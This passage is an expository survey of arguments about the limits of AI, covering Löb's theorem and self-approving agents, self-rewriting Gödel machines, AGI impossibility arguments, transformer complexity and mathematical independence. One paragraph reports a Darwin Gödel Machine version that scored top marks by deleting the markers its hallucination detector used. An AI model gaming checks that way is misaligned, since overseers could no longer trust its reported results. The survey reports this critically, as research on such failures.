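So F can prove "if F proves A, then A" only if it already proves A. To see why, suppose that F proves this statement, and add not-A to F as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that F does not prove A. It also proves that if F does not prove A, then adding not-A to F causes no contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding not-A to F leads to a contradiction, F proves A.

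In 2013 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for an agent that acts only on proof. The agent takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't approve the successor's actions one at a time, because the successor is supposed to think of actions that the agent has not considered. It needs a general guarantee:

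*For every action b, if F proves that b is safe, then b is safe.*

If F proves this, then for each action b it also proves "if F proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, F then proves that b is safe, even if b is disastrous. So if F is sound, it doesn't prove the guarantee, and the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The same theorem rules out the shortcut from the previous section, in which an accurate AI simply trusts itself. If the AI's certificates were the theorems of a system like F, and it certified that they were all true, it would certify everything.

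The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, provided F proves that the weaker system is sound. But that successor must then choose a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on down the line. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle and found some constructions that avoid the weakening. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes these as clever but nonstandard. It also mentions two less ambitious solutions. The successor could be a theorem-proving assistant that is not allowed to act, or the agent could be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its own code.

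The trouble also affects theories of knowledge and belief. The first three of Chalmers's conditions on a reasoner, from the discussion of Penrose, lead to Löb's theorem when beliefs replace proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once a reasoner can form sentences about its own beliefs. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

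Löb's theorem would limit people in the same way if they acted only on what they could prove. A professor who followed that rule could not let a student who used the professor's own methods work unsupervised. Real professors rely on the student's record, and an AI could do that too.

### Proof or experiment

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that relies on proof. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goals. If its axioms are true, it never makes a change that lowers its expected utility.

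Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new version is better, one has to prove that the old version does worse, which may be because it runs forever on some task. No formal system can prove every true statement that a program runs forever. The limitation is more severe in practice, because hardly anyone can prove that a change to a complicated program will be beneficial overall. The Löbian obstacle may also arise if the value of a rewrite depends on trusting the proofs that the new version will find, but it does not arise when the machine merely replaces a routine with a faster one that provably gives the same results.

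The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also rewrites itself, but it tests its changes by experiment instead of requiring a proof. It is a coding agent that uses a fixed language model and edits its own tools and instructions. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, and later versions can branch from them. Over 80 rounds, the best version's success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

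Test scores can be misleading. When the researchers asked the agent to stop inventing the results of tools it had not used, one version achieved a top score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. Moser and colleagues show that scores can also mislead without any cheating. In one example they construct, a program can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit. Each update lets it solve one more task within the limit but makes it unable to solve another. After five updates, the score within the time limit has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can solve only 5 tasks at all, down from 10. The gate accepts every update. They recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

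### Trusting oneself to a degree

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a mathematical account of how a reasoner can trust itself without being certain. Their algorithm, called a logical inductor, gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it day by day. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any efficiently computable betting strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

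As a result, the price of a provable statement approaches 1. The algorithm also learns to expect that F has no contradiction among its proofs of up to a million symbols, or any other computable length, without first checking them all. If F is consistent, the price of Cons(F) itself converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The algorithm can also rely on its own later probabilities. Today it gives A a probability of about 0.9 or more, conditional on its giving A a probability of at least 0.9 next year. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the algorithm never asserts that all its later conclusions will be true. The guarantee is approximate and holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

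In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time.

### Artemov's proof of consistency

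Most logicians take the second incompleteness theorem to mean that Peano Arithmetic (PA) can't prove its own consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov accepts the theorem but disagrees with this reading. He argues that the formula in the theorem, Cons(PA), does not express what Hilbert meant by consistency.

Cons(PA) is a single statement, that no number x codes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov reads Hilbert as concerned with a series of statements, one for each particular number: 0 does not code such a proof, 1 does not code such a proof, and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these by a calculation. Artemov asks for something more uniform, which he calls a selector proof. It has two parts:

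1. a procedure that takes any number n and writes out a proof in PA that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1;
2. a single proof in PA that the procedure always succeeds.

His procedure uses definitions of truth. By a theorem of Tarski's, PA cannot define truth for all its own statements at once, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a derivation, the procedure finds the most complex formula in it and chooses a definition that covers that level. It then shows that the axioms in the derivation are true by this definition and that the rules derive only true statements from true ones. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation does not end with it.

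PA can therefore prove that every statement in the series has a proof. To derive Cons(PA), the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, PA would also need to prove that each statement in the series is true if it has a proof, and Löb's theorem shows that it cannot.

The mathematics so far is compatible with everything Gödel proved. The dispute is about whether a selector proof counts as a "proof of consistency". Artemov argues from unusual interpretations of PA that contain infinite numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Cons(PA) is false in some of these, but only because an infinite number appears to code a contradiction, and no such number corresponds to a real proof. He concludes that Cons(PA) is a stronger condition than consistency. One can answer that Cons(PA) is meant to be about ordinary whole numbers, and is true of them exactly when PA is consistent.

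Artemov himself raises another difficulty. Consider a procedure that tests whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. If n doesn't, the procedure writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does, then PA proves every statement, so the procedure extends that proof into a proof that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. PA can also verify that this procedure always succeeds, but its success is no evidence that PA is consistent. The procedure works even for the "self-hating" version of PA, which proves its own inconsistency.

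To exclude such tricks, Artemov first requires a meaningful informal proof, then uses the formal version to check that the informal one assumes nothing beyond PA. He makes a fair point that the usual view needs a similar judgement, because PA does prove some contrived consistency formulas. But his informal proof relies on the axioms of PA to show that those same axioms are true, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts them.

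Artemov says that his result dismantles the argument of Lucas and Penrose and removes a perceived logical barrier to AI that verifies itself. The first claim is too strong, because Lucas challenges the machine to prove its Gödel sentence, which it still can't do. The second claim is true of an AI that checks derivations it already has. But an agent that must approve a successor in advance needs a general statement that covers proofs not yet found, and a selector proof does not provide one.

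## Arguments that human-level AI is possible in principle but out of reach

Some critics of AI grant that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, but argue that people will never find the right program, or could never have the resources to find or run it. Their arguments don't depend on Gödel's theorems or the halting problem. Because these arguments concern methods and resources, evidence from actual systems bears on them more directly than on the arguments of Lucas and Penrose.

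### Minds as complex systems

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe have defended an argument of this kind for years. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, put it in four steps:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. Computer programs implement mathematical models, so no program can behave in that way.
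3. Artificial general intelligence would require the ability to do so.
4. So there can be no artificial general intelligence.

Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) extends the argument from dialogue to the whole mind. It divides systems into "logic systems", which behave in ways that equations can capture, and complex systems, such as organisms and societies. Complex systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. Mathematicians can model them only partially and for limited purposes.

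The formal core of the case, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set it out, concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with one dollar and tosses a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over all players, the money grows by 5% per round, because half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies the money by

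1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

After 100 rounds the average over all players is about $131, while a typical player has about half a cent. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

Landgrebe and Smith think that human intelligence and its surroundings are more radically non-ergodic, with too little regularity for any model to capture them. A learning program reduces its errors on past examples, but its record on those examples is a reliable guide to its future performance only if future examples come from the same source. If human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, no set of training data will represent them, and good test results will not guarantee that the program can handle them.

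A few lines of arithmetic describe the coin game completely, so non-ergodicity alone is not the obstacle. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that such systems lack usable patterns. People also learn from the past, so the missing guarantee is a problem for them too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a human brain can respond adequately to a new situation without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. But the brain is a physical system, so if it manages without the guarantee, the lack of one can't be what stops machines.

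They do not dispute that the brain is physical. They answer the existence argument by saying that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for a brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They say they do not regard the dynamics as uncomputable once known. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. That is true, but the person being simulated can't predict it either, and a simulated mathematician would only have to cope as well as the original.

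Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody will copy a brain particle by particle. But they also need to show that no other method could produce a machine that does the same intellectual work.

### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university in Buffalo, denies that they have shown this. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, separates two things they might mean when they say that mathematics cannot model complex systems:

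- There are no currently known methods for doing it.
- There can never be any such methods.

Their book gives evidence for the first claim and concludes the second. It calls the impossibility mathematical and gives the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a halting tester exists, but the book contains no comparable proof about models of the mind. It argues instead that success would require a bigger discovery than calculus, which physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

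He also rejects the premise that emulating the human brain is the only way to build a general intelligence. Emulation reproduces a system's inner workings, but a program can get the same results by other means. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." A machine also doesn't have to meet one exact standard, because people's abilities vary and it only has to fall within the human range.

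Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, and that complex surroundings make this unattainable. Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have this reliability either. He thinks the important figure is the total number of serious accidents, which does not have to be zero.

Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never demanded perfection. In their view, nobody knows how to emulate intelligence even roughly, including that of a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. When Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of their standard examples of a complex process, has to do with thinking, they replied that there is a great deal of turbulence in the blood vessels supplying the brain. They also said that the limit comes from human mathematical ability, which lets us describe only regularities and almost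 certainly has a biological basis.

This answers the charge of perfectionism but strengthens Rapaport's main point. A problem that nobody knows how to solve is unsolved, and a belief about the limits of human mathematicians doesn't prove that it can't be solved. What mathematicians can write down also matters less than it once did. Engineers who train a language model don't supply equations for conversation, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve.

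Landgrebe and Smith apply their conclusion to trained models too. They regard language models as partial models of language, useful for producing mostly correct syntax, and deny that any training method will yield a full one. In October 2026 they made the testable prediction that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" if examiners keep test material out of training and constantly renew it.

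### Chaos and rounding errors

A related argument is that digital computers are the wrong kind of machine. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, the science writer Roger Highfield (2026) reports work by Peter Coveney of University College London and two colleagues on a simple chaotic process. The process takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant greater than one, drops the whole part of the result, and repeats.

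Suppose the constant is 2. For almost every starting number, the results go on for ever without settling into a pattern. But a computer normally stores a number as a fixed quantity of binary digits. Doubling moves each digit one place to the left, and the rule then drops the one in front of the point. A number with four binary digits soon runs out:

0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0

In decimal notation, this is 0.6875, 0.375, 0.75, 0.5, 0. The computer then gives 0 for ever. Storing more digits only delays the point at which it reaches 0. For most other constants the simulation looks plausible, but it can still contain significant errors. Brains are full of chaotic processes, so Highfield doubts that digital machines can reproduce what brains do.

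The errors occur because the program fixes the number of digits in advance. A program that starts with about a thousand extra binary digits can follow the process through a thousand doublings. So the result does not refute the premise that a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a physical process to any desired accuracy.

A simulation also doesn't have to retrace one exact path to be useful. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from slightly rounded numbers and got completely different weather, but the simulation still behaved like weather. Similarly, a tiny disturbance in someone's brain may change what they think of next without making them less intelligent. A simulation of a brain would have to preserve the general character of the brain's activity.

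Coveney's example shows that careless rounding can destroy even that, but the repair is easy in this case. If the program puts a random digit in the empty last place after each doubling, it never gets stuck, and its results have the same statistics as the true process. The motion of molecules constantly supplies brains with such randomness. Nobody has shown that an equally simple repair would work for a whole brain, or that thinking depends on the distant digits in the first place.

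Highfield is mainly concerned with consciousness, which is a separate matter from ability. Unlike Penrose, Highfield needs no new law of physics.

### The cost of learning human behaviour

Most current AI systems learn from data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that this approach cannot produce human-level AI with a realistic amount of computation. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, which implies that a suitable program exists. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method that people have invented or will ever invent.

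The engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has this form:

> *Given:* a limit K on the size of a program, and a way to draw samples from a distribution D of situations and the behaviour that people show in them.
>
> *Task:* find, with non-negligible probability, a program A no larger than K such that
>
> Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of choosing a human-like behaviour at random. The program has to beat chance by a margin ε(n) that shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. For example, if the margin is 1/n² and situations take 1,000 bits to describe, the program has to beat chance by only one in a million. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low on purpose, so that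 failing to meet it would be stronger evidence.

Their proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is samples of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and the task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem. Although the two cases are so different, telling them apart is intractable if, as most experts believe, NP-hard problems have no fast solution even with the help of randomness.

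Suppose now that a fast learning method M could solve AI-by-Learning. One could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Give M the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour", and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If it does clearly better than a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

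If a perfect program exists, then in at least one of the attempts M will very probably find a program that beats chance. If no program beats chance, M can't find one. The procedure would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so there is no such M.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed to learn human-like behaviour grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They say any system built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". Dividing the mind into separate abilities wouldn't help, they argue, because if engineers could build the parts by learning and combine them with feasible resources, they could produce the whole with feasible resources too.

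### Which data the proof is about

The reduction is sound, but it doesn't depend on anything specific to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D means the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial ones that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. M might learn well from human behaviour but fail on the artificial distributions, and then the procedure above would not work.

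Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows that the same proof would also rule out tasks that machines can learn. One could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics, yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. One could also substitute the task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is plainly easy.

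The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists already knew this in outline. For example, any computer can quickly calculate a cryptographic hash function, but the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that seeing examples doesn't help predict its output. The journalist Alexander Antipov (2026), in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?*, describes newer examples, in which researchers constructed systems resembling physical ones that change over time in ways no algorithm can reliably learn from any number of observations. In the extreme cases, no method does better than guessing.

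Human behaviour seems to have structure, unlike the output of a hash function. Someone playing chess follows the rules of chess, and someone writing English mostly follows its grammar. No learning method is best for all possible data, but people want one that suits the data they have, and a method can be built to suit such structure. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small detectors to every part of a picture, which helps because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears.

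Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that one can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes too little, since a distribution over strings that no person would ever produce can also meet it.

Defenders of the theorem could also appeal to the original paper's premise that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour would then include examples of hash functions and everything else that is hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people write down their intermediate steps, which makes the procedure much easier to learn. If the data omitted the steps or concealed a secret key, learning might be impossible, but another person would face the same difficulty.

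Guerzhoy does not claim to prove that human behaviour is learnable. The proof could conceivably be repaired, but that would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

The theorem's low standard also makes it hard to apply to existing systems. Van Rooij and colleagues say that current AI fails even to beat chance by the required margin. But almost none of the possible 50-character strings is a reply that a person might give to a simple question, so the chance of producing one at random is practically zero, and language models give such replies all the time. Careful tests may still show many differences between these models and people, as van Rooij and colleagues emphasise, but those differences don't put the models at the level of chance. The conclusion about present systems therefore doesn't hold, although the theorem still could, because it is about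 what happens as situations grow without limit.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a problem for anyone who thinks that producing human-level minds is intractable for any physical process. Evolution produced them, so either the task is tractable, perhaps because P = NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This inference is hasty, because intractability concerns how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, and evolution had to succeed only once, at one size. Van Rooij and colleagues could add that evolution did not work by sampling human behaviour. Still, the example is a reminder that an intractable general problem can have a particular case that nature solved.

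Guerzhoy also finds that many familiar doubts about language models, when stated precisely, are claims about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that human-level language requires an internal model of the world. A large enough neural network could represent such a model, so the open question is whether training on text would produce it.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

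Other critics focus on what a language model could represent even with perfect training. Some compare language models to the older n-gram models, which choose each word by counting which words have followed the last few. An n-gram model uses only a fixed number of preceding words, so it can't add whole numbers of every length, because a carry can start further back than that. A transformer language model can use everything in its input, so this particular limit doesn't apply to it.

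A transformer has a different limit, which comes from its fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the model's information about every word at once, so a longer text adds work to each layer but does not add layers. A calculation in which each step depends on the one before may therefore need more steps than the layers can perform.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with realistic limits on the precision of its numbers can do no more in one pass than circuits in a class called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth, however long the input is, and are built from simple components that can output the majority value of their inputs.

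Imagine five cups in a row and a list of swaps, such as "first and third, second and fifth". The task is to say where each cup ends up. If TC⁰ is smaller than a slightly larger class called NC¹, as most experts believe, no transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length. (With four cups, TC⁰ circuits are enough.)

A person who had to answer after one glance at a long list of swaps would also fail. People go through the swaps in order, and a language model can do the same by writing down the arrangement after each swap, so that each new line requires only one small update to the last. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a second paper that how much a transformer can do depends on how many steps it may write. With a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, it can solve the cup problem. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer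 can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 with small transformers trained on several step-by-step problems, including one equivalent to the cups. Shallow models did far better when they wrote out the steps than when they had to answer at once.

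Tools further extend what a model can compute. A model that can write and run a program doesn't have to do the calculation itself, and one that can save notes in files isn't limited to the text it can take in at once. With unlimited time and storage, such a system can compute whatever a Turing machine can.

### Do agents fail beyond a fixed complexity?

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion about AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They observed that a transformer given N words or word pieces does a number of operations roughly proportional to N² to produce the next one, whatever the question is. A theorem from 1965 proves that some problems require more operations than any such limit allows. They argued that a language model or agent will therefore inevitably get a task wrong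 if it requires more operations than the limit, and can't reliably check another agent's work on it.

One of their examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method, which takes about n³ multiplications. But larger matrices also make the input longer, and a transformer does more computation on a longer input. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, and the schoolbook method needs a million multiplications. A transformer reading 20,000 numbers compares about 200 million pairs of them in each layer. So the number of operations doesn't rule out doing the multiplication in a single pass, and a model that writes out its answer makes at least one pass for each of the answer's 10,000 numbers.

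The Sikkas argued, for two reasons, that models that reason in writing before they answer do not avoid the same limit. One reason is that each step is still subject to it. But any computer works by combining limited steps, and one step of a Turing machine does almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that allowing a transformer more steps raises the complexity of the problems it can solve, so there is no fixed ceiling.

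Their other reason, that models can take far fewer steps than many tasks need, is a real constraint. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Landgrebe and Smith also cite, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Models from early 2025 solved it with a few discs and failed completely at around ten. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million. Length doesn't fully explain the failures, because some models stopped well before reaching their output limit. But a program of a few lines can print every move for any number of discs, and a model that can run programs only needs to write those lines.

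A system that lacks the computation to complete a task can also report this instead of hallucinating an answer. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, conceded part of the case in an interview with *Wired* in January 2026. He said that the limits apply to a language model on its own, and that engineers can overcome them by building other components around it.

### A test with unfamiliar games

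The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests of general ability that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. The score depends partly on how many actions a system takes compared with people. At launch, people could solve every game, and the leading AI models scored under 1%.

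By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the foundation's results and also reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra reached 100%. Part of the model's apparent limit therefore came from the setup, much as a transformer can do more when it is allowed to write down its steps.

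These scores do not contradict the theorems. Every benchmark contains finitely many questions of limited size, whereas the theorem about transformers concerns lists of every length, and the one by van Rooij and colleagues concerns every distribution that a computer can sample. A transformer could track a hundred swaps perfectly in one pass in every test ever run and still fail on some longer list. For the same reason, a low score would not have confirmed the theorems. The theorems also do not imply that scores would rise from under 1% in March to over 70% in November.

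Predictions drawn from the theorems, however, can be tested, because they are about actual systems. If someone infers from a worst-case result that machines will fail at unfamiliar tasks that people find easy, a test made of such tasks can show the inference was wrong. Landgrebe and Smith make this kind of prediction about material absent from training, and the scores count against it. They could answer that the games are logic systems, because people wrote their fixed rules, and that coping with a playground full of children is different. That distinction is fair, but it narrows their prediction.

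Landgrebe and Smith also give good reasons for caution about benchmarks in general. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When a harder test that included private code was released in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct answers, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such failures show only that a particular test is unreliable, and do not prove their thesis.

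Unfamiliar games are harder to memorise, though developers can train models on similar ones. A high score on unfamiliar games is evidence that a system can learn new rules by experiment. It is much weaker evidence that the system can do work that takes months or has no clear way to win.

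## How often hard mathematical problems have no proof either way

When a famous problem stays unsolved for long enough, people often suggest that it is independent of the usual axioms (ZFC), meaning that it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. A mathematician may therefore spend years on a problem that those axioms cannot settle. Gödel's theorem guarantees that ZFC, if it is consistent, leaves some statements undecided, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is a question people were already asking.

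### Questions about infinite sets

Two infinite sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and conjectured that no set has a size in between. *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven* (Bischoff, 2026) calls this conjecture, the continuum hypothesis, probably the most famous statement that can be neither proved nor disproved in ZFC.

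Gödel showed that if ordinary set theory is consistent, it remains consistent with the continuum hypothesis added as an axiom. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed the same for its negation. Both started from a model, meaning a collection of objects that satisfies all the axioms. Gödel cut his down to a smaller one in which the hypothesis is true, and Cohen added sets to his to get a larger one in which it is false. The Gödel sentence of a consistent system is true, but these results don't suggest whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

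Whitehead's problem looks more like everyday mathematics. An abelian group is a collection with an operation that behaves like addition. It is free if one can write every member in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of certain basic members. There is essentially only one way to extend a free group by the integers. Around 1950 the British mathematician J. H. C. Whitehead asked whether free groups are the only abelian groups with this property. For groups no larger than the set of whole numbers, the answer is yes. In 1974 Saharon Shelah proved that ZFC doesn't settle the question for larger groups. This surprised algebraists because its statement doesn't involve sizes of infinity.

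In his 2003 survey *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*, Aaronson suggests expecting a definite answer to a question only when one can phrase it in terms of a physical process that one can imagine. Questions about whole numbers and programs pass this test. A question that fails is whether any set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. A programmer asked to write a program that loops through all sets of real numbers and halts if it finds such a set could fairly object that the request makes no sense.

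### Theorems that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove

Some statements about whole numbers are independent too, but the best-known examples are independent only of Peano Arithmetic. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described the following process. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 by 4 and subtract 1, and continue like this. Starting from 3, the process gives

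3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0

Starting from 4, the process gives 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps climbing for an extremely long time. But this sequence too reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that the process reaches 0 from every starting number.

His proof replaces the base at each stage by ω, the first transfinite ordinal. The sequence that starts from 3 then becomes

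ω + 1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0

Changing the base has no effect on these ordinals, and subtracting 1 always gives a smaller one. A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, so the process must end.

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano Arithmetic does not prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that a certain process ends for every starting number. For any particular starting number, though, Peano Arithmetic does prove that the process ends.

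Paris and Leo Harrington found an earlier example in 1977 by modifying Ramsey's theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. It also covers larger groups, and relations among three or more people at a time. Paris and Harrington numbered the people and required the group one finds to have at least as many members as its lowest number. Peano Arithmetic proves the finite version of Ramsey's theorem but not this variant.

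ZFC proves both Goodstein's theorem and the Paris–Harrington theorem, so mathematicians regard both as settled.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can do this. The proof shows how to turn any program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that worked for every equation would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

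This theorem is no reason to give up on a particular equation. The equation 6x + 4y = 1 has no whole-number solution, because the left side is always even. The equation

x³ + y³ + z³ = 42

defeated people who searched for solutions from the 1950s until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one in which each number has 17 digits. If an equation has a solution, a long enough search will find it. So an equation can be independent of ZFC only if it has no solution.

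Such equations exist if ZFC is consistent. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed one in 2012. It has a solution only if a closely related theory is inconsistent, and that theory is consistent if ZFC is. ZFC therefore can't prove that the equation has no solution. But Carl and Moroz designed the equation for this purpose, and nobody had been trying to solve it.

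### Busy beavers

The Busy Beaver function gives a more systematic way to look for the point at which questions become unanswerable. Take all Turing machines with n internal states and two symbols, start each on a blank tape, and ignore those that run for ever. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it stops. (Tibor Radó, who invented the game in 1962, originally counted marks on the tape.)

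No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps, and if it was still going we would know that it never stops. This would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is also undecidable. But each particular value is a definite number, and mathematicians know the first five:

| n | BB(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
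| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

In 1963 Radó thought that the four-state case was "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870, the number of steps taken by the best machine then known. The online collaboration mentioned earlier, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it in 2024.

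Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. The collaboration reduced the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out those that differ from others only in unimportant ways. Machines that halt are easy to deal with, because one can run them. For the rest, the collaborators wrote "deciders", programs that each recognise some kinds of endless behaviour. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the whole argument.

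The five-state machines are useful evidence about how common independence is, because nobody chose them for being easy to analyse. All 181 million questions had answers, and according to BusyBeaverWiki, the proof uses no technique beyond standard set theory. But these machines are very small, and larger ones can express harder questions. Some six-state machines already lead to problems that the collaboration considers mathematically hard. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

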